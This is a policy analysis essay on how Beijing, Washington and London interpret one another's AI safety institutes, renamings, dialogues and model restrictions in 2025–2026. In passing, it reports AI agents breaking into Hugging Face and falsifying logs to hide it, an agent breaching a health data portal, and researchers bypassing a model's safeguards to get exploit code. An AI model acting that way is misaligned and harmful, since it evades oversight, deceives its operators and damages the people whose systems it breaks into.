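After its members met in San Diego in December 2025, the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported the change as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The UK became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which gives no reason for the new role.

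The network's work changed less than its name. Its joint tests had examined evaluation methods since 2024, and in February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions about automated evaluation. The United States had not taken part in the test of AI agents, but it had not withdrawn from the network, since it hosted the San Diego meeting and took part in this later work.

Several members kept the word "safety" in the names of their own institutes after the network dropped it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Korea AI Safety Institute still used it in June 2026, when they published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The paper followed up a problem from the network's test by giving agents 12 routine jobs, such as setting up a new employee, to see whether the agents would leak sensitive information when no one was attacking them. Kenya's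 institute also still has "safety" in its name, and Japan's still had it at the end of 2025. Australia chose the word for a new institute that it announced in November 2025, shortly before the network dropped it.

The network's new name gives a rival little evidence that ten governments are losing interest in safety, because a shared name has to suit every member and the British and American institutes had already dropped the word. National names are not much better evidence, since keeping a name takes as little effort as changing one. At most, an ally that adopts "safety" after Washington has abandoned it shows that it is not simply copying the Americans.

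The new name did not bring China any closer to membership, but the United Nations may offer a way around the problem. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, wants to link the institutes' work with the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, which all 193 member states established. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she argues that this would give the institutes a more global understanding of what to measure. The link would also suit Beijing, which prefers to discuss AI at the UN, and Chinese scientists could question the network's findings without their government having to ask for a seat. They would still miss the practical part of membership, which is running the same test as foreign evaluators and finding out why the results differ.

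## How Beijing, Washington and London read one another's moves

Officials in Beijing may have drawn conclusions from a renaming in London that were quite different from the sensible ones. Establishing how people in each capital interpreted the others' moves therefore takes evidence of what they said and did. Official statements show what a government will say in public, but diplomats choose their words for effect and may answer politely while judging harshly. Advisers and scholars at state-linked institutions usually speak more freely, though perhaps only for themselves. Outside analysts' opinions are the weakest evidence, because they mostly infer a government's thinking from its public acts.

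### Beijing on the Western institutes

The most direct Chinese comment on the foreign institutes comes from Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who championed CnAISDA. At a forum in Paris on 10 February 2025, the day before the association's launch, someone asked her why China had no AI safety institute. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she replied that China had set up a government-backed network "equivalent to other countries' AISIs" and had been following those institutes' development. People close to the Chinese government were therefore watching the institutes, though Fu no longer held office and her own research centre published the account.

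She spoke of "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" and did not treat the American institute as a sign of good intentions. She ranked geopolitical interference as a third kind of AI safety concern, after the risks of using the technology and of developing it. She also worried more about the complete opacity of some large companies' models than about open-source AI. A testing institute could partly address that concern by publishing its findings.

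According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, China's delegation to the Paris summit was even more suspicious. The delegates believed the Biden administration had used the international network to standardise model testing within the West, setting rules without China. The newsletter names nobody, so this is second-hand evidence. If it is accurate, the delegation saw the institutes mainly as an alliance writing rules for everyone else, and any message about the founders' concern for safety made little impression. Some Chinese experts feared that the exclusion would push China to build a rival system of standards.

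Geopolitechs also reports that Vice President JD Vance's attack on European-style regulation at the summit shocked some Chinese attendees, who had assumed that Washington and Brussels agreed about AI safety. Vance spoke in February, almost four months before Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of the US institute's name in June, so observers who had already changed their minds about Washington had less to learn from the new name.

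*Paris AI Summit* (ap Dafydd 2025), a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, explained Britain's behaviour in Paris quite differently from Britain's domestic critics. It suggested that the summit's declaration had antagonised the British government by ignoring the consensus reached at Bletchley on smarter-than-human AI. On that account, Britain refused to sign because it cared more about extreme risks than the other governments did. Two days later Peter Kyle renamed the UK institute, which would have puzzled anyone who had believed CGTN. But one line in one broadcast is weak evidence of what Chinese officials thought.

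All these people were reacting to events before Kyle's announcement, so their remarks cannot show how Beijing read either his renaming or Lutnick's. Chinese-language commentary published after the two renamings, from Tsinghua, the industry ministry's think tanks or state media, would be much better evidence. Without it, any claim that Beijing saw the new names as a retreat from safety, or ignored them, is a guess.

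### Washington and London on China's association

American and British officials' views of CnAISDA are harder to establish. Lutnick's June 2025 statement was about adversaries' models and did not mention the association. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed the same concern in November 2026, arguing that a technological lead was the best American defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Officials who judge China by its models may have little interest in an association with no staff. But as far as is known, neither man was asked about CnAISDA on these occasions, and an official opinion is more likely to appear in congressional hearings or evidence to a parliamentary committee.

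Outside analysts can't fill that gap. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, but they were studying how CnAISDA came about. They expected it to have trouble working with the United States because CAISI's future was uncertain, the Trump administration stressed AI's opportunities over its dangers, and both countries had hawks. This is their forecast, and American officials may have seen the matter differently. It does show a practical drawback of weakening an institute, since a Chinese association meant for talking to foreign institutes is less useful to Beijing if the American one may not last.

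There is better evidence of how London and Washington regarded each other's institutes. Their evaluators still trusted each other enough to test Kimi K3 together in July 2026, whatever ministers on either side thought of the new names.

### Beijing's answer to "super intelligence"

China has officially responded to one American name change, though it was for the technology rather than the institute. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, President Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" calling AI "super intelligence". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

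The Chinese Foreign Ministry's answer on 26 September was more guarded. A spokesperson said China attached importance to the US position and respected the US choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). AFP noted in *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, published in The Straits Times, that Beijing had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's description of Xi's opinion.

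Beijing kept the term "artificial intelligence" when Washington used "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts of the agreement they reached during the visit, which are almost identical except that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The presidents met again in November. In Beijing's account of that meeting, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*, Trump welcomed cooperation on "super intelligence" while Xi still spoke of artificial intelligence. Chinese officials were apparently willing to use the American term only when reporting an American's views.

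In public, Beijing treated the new term as Washington's business and drew no conclusions about safety from it. This was reasonable, since Trump was imposing the word on every federal agency. But Chinese officials wanted the summit to look like a success and would probably have been gracious whatever they thought. The spokesperson also left room for a later change, saying that the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed.

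### Whether one government's move changed another's

A government's behaviour can be better evidence of how it read a rival's move than its polite remarks. It may cite the rival's institute when it changes its own, seek or refuse contact with the rival's staff, or alter a policy soon after the move.

The founding of CnAISDA is the clearest case of influence. In a document circulated at its launch, the association noted that various countries had already established AI safety research organisations. This is consistent with Singer and colleagues' interview-based account of how the campaign for a Chinese institute began, and with Fu's remark that China had been following the foreign institutes.

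But the experts needed a body that foreign institutes would recognise and talk to, and they could want one without believing that the British or American government was sincere. Singer and colleagues describe ideas spreading between political systems, each of which adapts them to its own circumstances. The foreign institutes thus influenced China as examples to copy, but there is much less reason to think that China took them as evidence of British or American priorities.

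Evidence about contact is mixed. Digital Watch's *China looks to build consensus on AI at Global Summit* cited reports before the Paris summit suggesting that the American delegation would include no technical staff from the US institute. If so, American evaluators missed the event at which CnAISDA introduced itself. They would also have missed every other country's institute, and CnAISDA had not yet launched, so their absence was hardly a refusal to meet the Chinese. Members of American and British delegations attended CnAISDA's closed meeting in Shanghai the following year.

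Timing is the easiest evidence to collect and to misread. Each row of this table pairs one government's move with a later move by another.

| Earlier move | Later move | Gap | Evidence of influence, or another explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK and US institutes announced, November 2023 | CnAISDA launched, February 2025 | 15 months | Interviews and the launch document support influence |
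| CnAISDA launched, 11 February 2025 | UK institute renamed, 14 February 2025 | Three days | The gap is too short for a considered response |
| CnAISDA launched, February 2025 | US puts the association's member BAAI on its Entity List, March 2025 | About a month | Officials usually justify such listings by military ties |
| UK institute renamed, February 2025 | US institute renamed, June 2025 | Under four months | Trump's return changed the politics of "safety" for both |
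| US institute told to stop publishing, June 2026 | China's security minister calls for a system to control AI risks, September 2026 | About three months | More capable models and serious incidents gave China reasons of its own |

The only pair with good evidence of influence has the longest gap. Governments change their institutes often enough that some moves will fall close together by chance. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that a government makes such a change once every eight months on average, at random and for purely domestic reasons. The probability of at least one change in the four months after a rival's move is then:

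1 − e^(−4/8) ≈ 0.39

So even if the government had never heard of any of the rival's moves, nearly two in five of them would seem to have provoked a response.

Two governments may also be reacting to the same event. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions both incidents. The incidents gave officials in any country a reason to want more control over AI, regardless of what had happened to the US institute.

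The order of events can mislead about who influenced whom. London renamed its institute before Washington did, but one of Kyle's critics suspected that he was accommodating a US administration whose views were already well known. If that critic was right, Washington influenced London's decision despite renaming its own institute later.

A lack of change also does not prove a lack of influence. Chinese officials paid more attention to loss of control in 2026, while the US institute was losing its leadership and its freedom to publish. This counts against the fear that American neglect would quickly make Beijing careless too. But Chinese concern might have grown faster if Washington had kept publishing its tests. Showing influence would require more specific evidence than dates, such as an internal document that discusses the rival's move, an account from a participant in the decision, or a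 copied detail that domestic politics would not have produced.

### The US–China dialogue and the institutes

When Beijing and Washington agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University (2026) said the May meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The two sides discussed AI again in September during economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

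The agreement later that month created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of such talks and jointly prevent misuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Neither government gave an institute a role in the published passages on the dialogue and the channel.

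In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted their dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. A serious exchange of methods would need evaluators from the US institute and from CnAISDA's members, or others with the same skills.

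Such an exchange could also partly make up for the halt to American reports. But the talks have developed alongside trade negotiations, and the Treasury and the White House could easily speak for the evaluators without including them.

The incident channel might also need the institutes. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the 2026 Shanghai conference, told VOA that one government might alert the other if an autonomous AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert. Triolo thought technical staff could work through existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

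Other specialists had more dangerous incidents in mind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. In such an emergency, an institute would mainly help work out what the AI system had done.

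Neither institute could run the channel now, because the American one cannot order a company to report an accident and CnAISDA, as far as is known, has no staff to take calls. Giving either institute this job, with the powers and staff to do it, would be much better evidence of its government's priorities than anything the two sides have said about the dialogue so far.

### What came of the November exchange

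The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while Beijing said "in November". The Korea Times interpreted the White House's wording as a reference to the presidents' meeting at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, and Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent gave CNBC a more definite account, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.

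The two accounts are compatible but different. Xinhua reports that Xi called for human control and does not mention military decisions, whereas Bessent describes human control as a rule that both presidents accepted. He may have added a detail that Beijing left out, or he may have made a general remark sound like a commitment. An official American account could have helped clarify this, but the government had not published one when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared after the meeting.

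Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account, as reported, mentions a separate session of the dialogue or a role for the institutes, and neither describes the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected ten days earlier. Officials may have held a working session without announcing it, but only a conversation between the two presidents is public, and there is no sign that an evaluator from either country took part.

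Both presidents also had reasons to be friendly that had little to do with AI safety. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese organisations can rent in overseas data centres. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that Beijing needed to stop export controls from escalating and that Trump was Xi's "best option". Xi may therefore have offered cooperation on AI partly to keep Trump's goodwill, whatever he thought of American safety policy.

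Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that some aspects of AI were bad and needed careful management. In the same speech, he rejected any "globalist" regulation that might restrain it, Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported. A Chinese official could read the speech as evidence that Trump takes AI risk seriously or that he does not, and would learn more from what the Americans brought to a technical meeting.

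Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested to a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

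## Whether an institute's standing shows how much a government cares about safety

A Chinese adviser preparing for the December summit in Miami might want a quick way to judge how seriously Washington takes the dangers of AI, and the troubles of the US institute seem to offer one. An American official could judge Beijing in the same way, from CnAISDA's lack of staff and money. Both would be relying on four premises:

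1. Governments that give AI safety high priority keep strong institutes.
2. Governments that give it low priority let their institutes weaken.
3. Outsiders can tell a strong institute from a weak one.
4. What outsiders see will stay true for long enough to act on.

All four are plausible, and an observer who accepts them can judge how much a government cares about safety just by looking up its institute's budget, staff and recent reports. But China and the United States are both counterexamples.

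### China regulates AI through other bodies

CnAISDA places no duties on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues describe it as a way for China to take part in international discussions without binding safety requirements that could make its companies less competitive. An American official who looked only at the association might conclude that China leaves AI companies alone, but other Chinese bodies regulate them in detail. The main rules and standards that took effect between September 2025 and January 2026 are these:

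| Rule or standard | In force from | What it requires | Main concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, from the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for them | Fake content |
| GB 45438-2025, a mandatory national standard | 1 September 2025 | Sets out how to make those labels | Fake content |
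| GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on basic security for generative AI services | 1 November 2025 | Developers screen their training data and test their models' answers | Mostly forbidden or harmful content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, from the national legislature's Standing Committee | 1 January 2026 | The state is to improve ethical norms for AI and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision | AI risks in general |

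The standard on generative AI is the closest of these to model evaluation. It is formally voluntary, but regulators rely on it when deciding whether to register a chatbot for public use. A developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draws a sample from it, and must show that at least 90 percent of the model's answers are acceptable. The questions must cover risks that include inciting people to overthrow the state, damaging the national image, discrimination and leaking trade secrets.

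These mostly control a model's output. None of the four sets a test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its operators' control. In China, tests for such dangers come from research bodies, and the results are not binding. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's members test for both kinds of risk, including answers that harm China's image and advice on making dangerous chemicals.

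The first premise is therefore wrong about content control, which the Chinese government gives high priority and enforces through its internet regulator, with no role for its institute. The premise is more accurate for catastrophic risk, where China has neither a strong institute nor a binding rule. An official who infers from CnAISDA's limited resources that catastrophic risk was a secondary concern in 2025 would probably be right, though the lack of binding rules is better evidence of this than the lack of staff.

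A larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence that Chinese leaders were focusing on frontier risks, as AI Frontiers suggests, but they could act without the association. A regulator that already tests chatbots before public release could add questions about weapons or self-copying. A compulsory test for dangerous abilities in a Chinese AI standard would be better evidence of official concern than a budget for CnAISDA, because companies would have to change what they do.

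### Washington restricted models without relying on its institute

The adviser in Beijing infers from an institute's weakness that its government gives safety a low priority. This does not follow, even if low priority can weaken an institute, because a quarrel over personnel or a contest between agencies may also weaken one. In June 2026, the month the White House told the US institute to stop publishing, the US government also took its strongest action yet against an American AI model.

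Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

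Senior officials spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were among those who held tense calls with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everybody.

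This step was legally risky for the government, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the legal theory as novel. The Commerce Department had apparently never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely did not count as an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power in June.

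The White House's feud with Anthropic could explain the order even if officials had no concern about safety. But officials soon made a similar request of OpenAI, which had no known feud with the White House. *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026) reports that Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked the company to offer its next model first to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). He said publicly that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked having the government choose the customers, according to *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* (The Straits Times).

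Transformer describes the US institute as "only peripherally involved" in restricting Anthropic's models and in delaying and then approving GPT-5.6. The institute's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the Anthropic model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline, but their findings had little apparent effect. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among Bessent, Lutnick, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the investor David Sacks and several business leaders.

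The institute may have mattered more when Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also wrote that the institute's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting that verdict, and the institute is not known to have published its own. Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles had pressed Lutnick's department to restore access, so the tests may have supported a decision that others wanted for their own reasons.

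The adviser would therefore be wrong to infer from the institute's weakness that Washington did not care about dangerous models. But the concern shown by the two episodes is narrower than "safety". Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the June order to fears that a Chinese group had used Mythos and might copy it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that this account has a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. Even without that account, Beijing had grounds to suspect that Washington was protecting its own advantage, because Lutnick's order left Americans free to use both models. They lost access only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones.

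The delay to GPT-5.6 is better evidence of caution because it held back an American company's sales to American customers. Still, officials seem to have been worried mainly about cyberattacks in both cases, so neither is strong evidence of how they regard the risk of losing control of AI.

A strong institute also doesn't prove that a government cares about safety, because a government with little interest in safety can keep one for other reasons, such as the economic growth that British ministers hoped for.

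### Classified tests and unpublished decisions

Anyone can read an institute's budget or notice that its director has left, but it is much harder to find out how much dangerous-capability testing a government does, because more of that work is becoming secret.

The executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. They were also to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that the NSA would administer the benchmarks. If the NSA tests more models while the US institute publishes less, an outsider will see a decline in testing even though the total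 has gone up.

Lutnick's order to Anthropic was also secret at first. Hoefer wrote three days later that the government had not published the letter and that nearly everything known about it was second-hand, much of it from parties with a stake in the dispute. According to Gold, the AI companies were confused about which agency was in charge, since the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic from the Commerce Department. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that even the institute's staff didn't know why their superiors told them in May to take down the announcement of new testing agreements, and a foreign embassy is unlikely to know more than they did.

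A rival's intelligence service may know more than the public does, but stolen information is hard to use in a public argument for cooperation, and officials may distrust it if it contradicts what they can see.

To illustrate how much such confusion matters with invented figures, suppose that 80 percent of governments that give safety high priority have strong institutes, and 30 percent of those that give it low priority do. An analyst starts with a 30 percent probability that a certain government gives safety high priority. If she knows its institute is weak, her estimate falls to about 11 percent. If secrecy leads her to misjudge one institute in four, whether strong or weak, then judging this one weak lowers her estimate only to 20 percent, about half as large a change.

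In practice, the two kinds of error may not be equally common. Secret testing makes a careful government look careless, and it also lets a careless government excuse itself by hinting at classified work that does not exist. Outsiders have the same trouble judging China, where Singer and colleagues found that the quality and nature of evaluations by CnAISDA's members were sometimes unclear.

### How long the evidence lasts

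How long an observation about an institute has to stay true depends on the decision the rival government is making. To decide whether to send evaluators to a meeting, the rival only needs to know whether the institute will still have someone to receive them next month, but to decide whether to slow its own frontier development, it needs to be confident that what it observes will stay true for years.

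American policy in 2026 gave little reason for that kind of confidence. Trump rejected an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. He signed a reduced version on 2 June. His commerce secretary imposed the controls on Anthropic on 12 June and removed them on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had made several promises to the government in return. An observer with good evidence could have reached opposite conclusions about American caution in May, mid-June and July.

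An election can change more than a few weeks of argument can. Because no law establishes the US institute, a new administration can reshape it by announcement, and the UK institute lost its parent department soon after Andy Burnham took office. In an earlier section's invented example, an analyst reached an estimate of 0.81 after seeing a government found a funded body with legal powers. Suppose she needs the finding to hold for five years and sees a 0.40 chance of a new government in that time. If she knows nothing about the successor, she should give it the original probability of 0.30. Her estimate for the government in power in five years is then 0.60 × 0.81 + 0.40 × 0.30, or about 0.61.

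China's labelling rules are better evidence of lasting policy than anything CnAISDA has done, because they stay in force until someone repeals them, whereas the association could stop meeting without anyone breaking a rule.

A testing team takes years to build, so an institute's standing lags behind official concern when that concern rises quickly. In the spring of 2026, models that could carry out cyberattacks alarmed Washington. An office with a $10 million appropriation could not have grown to match that alarm by June, even with everyone's support. Alarmed officials turned to agencies that already had staff, secrecy and legal powers. The institute's budget in a year or two may show whether they also wanted lasting civilian expertise.

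### Renamings meant for voters and companies

Some people would say that rivals should ignore the names of institutes altogether, because governments choose the names for audiences at home. There is good evidence that governments do this, since Lutnick, Kyle and Trump all seem to have had mainly voters and companies in mind. A Chinese official who treats the names as messages to Beijing is therefore wrong about who they are meant for.

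But a renaming aimed at a domestic audience can still serve as an index, and a rival may find it more reliable than a message because it wasn't staged for foreigners. Lutnick had little motive to deceive China when he complained to American companies about "censorship and regulations". He did have a motive to please those companies, but his choice of whom to please is also evidence of the government's priorities. A minister who expected to lose more votes over an AI disaster than over regulation would have been slower to drop "safety".

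This answer works only up to a point, because a renaming is still done for show even if foreigners are not the intended audience. Lutnick could exaggerate the change to please companies while his evaluators went on testing for much the same dangers, which is roughly what happened in 2025. A rival government listening in would then have been misled.

An institute's name also doesn't show how much a minister cares about safety if political pressure would have made any minister choose it. Lutnick might have dropped "safety" to protect the institute from Trump if he was worried about AI, and dropped it anyway if he wasn't. In that case, the new name shows only what was popular in Washington in 2025.

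Politicians also know that foreigners are listening. Kyle announced the new name to an international audience in Munich, and Trump recommended "super intelligence" to the UN General Assembly. Once a government expects rivals to study its domestic announcements, it can write them to influence those rivals. The announcements then lose the one advantage of an index, which is that it wasn't designed to influence the observer.

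The objection is therefore right about most names, but not about everything a government does for domestic reasons. Whatever the motive, a rival can learn from Kyle's decision to drop bias from the UK institute's remit, or from the White House's removal of Collin Burns, because such acts change what an institute can do. When only the name changes, a rival should wait to see whether the staff start doing anything different.

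### The inference that survives

A rival can still draw a weaker conclusion from an institute's decline, but it has to consider one risk at a time and look at the whole government instead of one office. The government probably gives a particular risk fairly low priority if the institute loses people, money or independence for a long period, similar offices have not suffered in the same way, and no other body takes over the institute's work on that risk. The rival can be more confident in this conclusion the longer all three conditions last, though a single public act by another agency can overturn it.

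This test gives the adviser in Beijing no reason to think that Washington is indifferent to hacking. The NSA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Director have all taken up the subject, and the government has delayed or restricted the models of two leading companies because of it. The long vacancy at the top of the US institute is modest evidence that Washington is indifferent to loss of control, since the classified benchmarks measure hacking ability and no other American agency is publicly known to have taken charge of testing whether an AI system might evade its operators. The evidence is only modest because the institute still employs specialists in that subject and may be testing for it in secret.

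An American official who applies the same test to China will get a mixed result. In 2025 the natural conclusion was that safety was a low priority for China's government, but by September 2026 the internet regulator and the minister of state security were both speaking about AI risks with more urgency. If either of them requires developers to test for loss of control, CnAISDA's lack of staff will be evidence only of how China divides up the work.

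A strong institute also supports only a limited conclusion. The UK institute's funding and research show that the British government will pay to learn about catastrophic risks, but not that it would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The US government did restrict such models in June 2026, while its institute was losing influence. Anyone who had ranked the two governments by their institutes would have expected Britain to act first.
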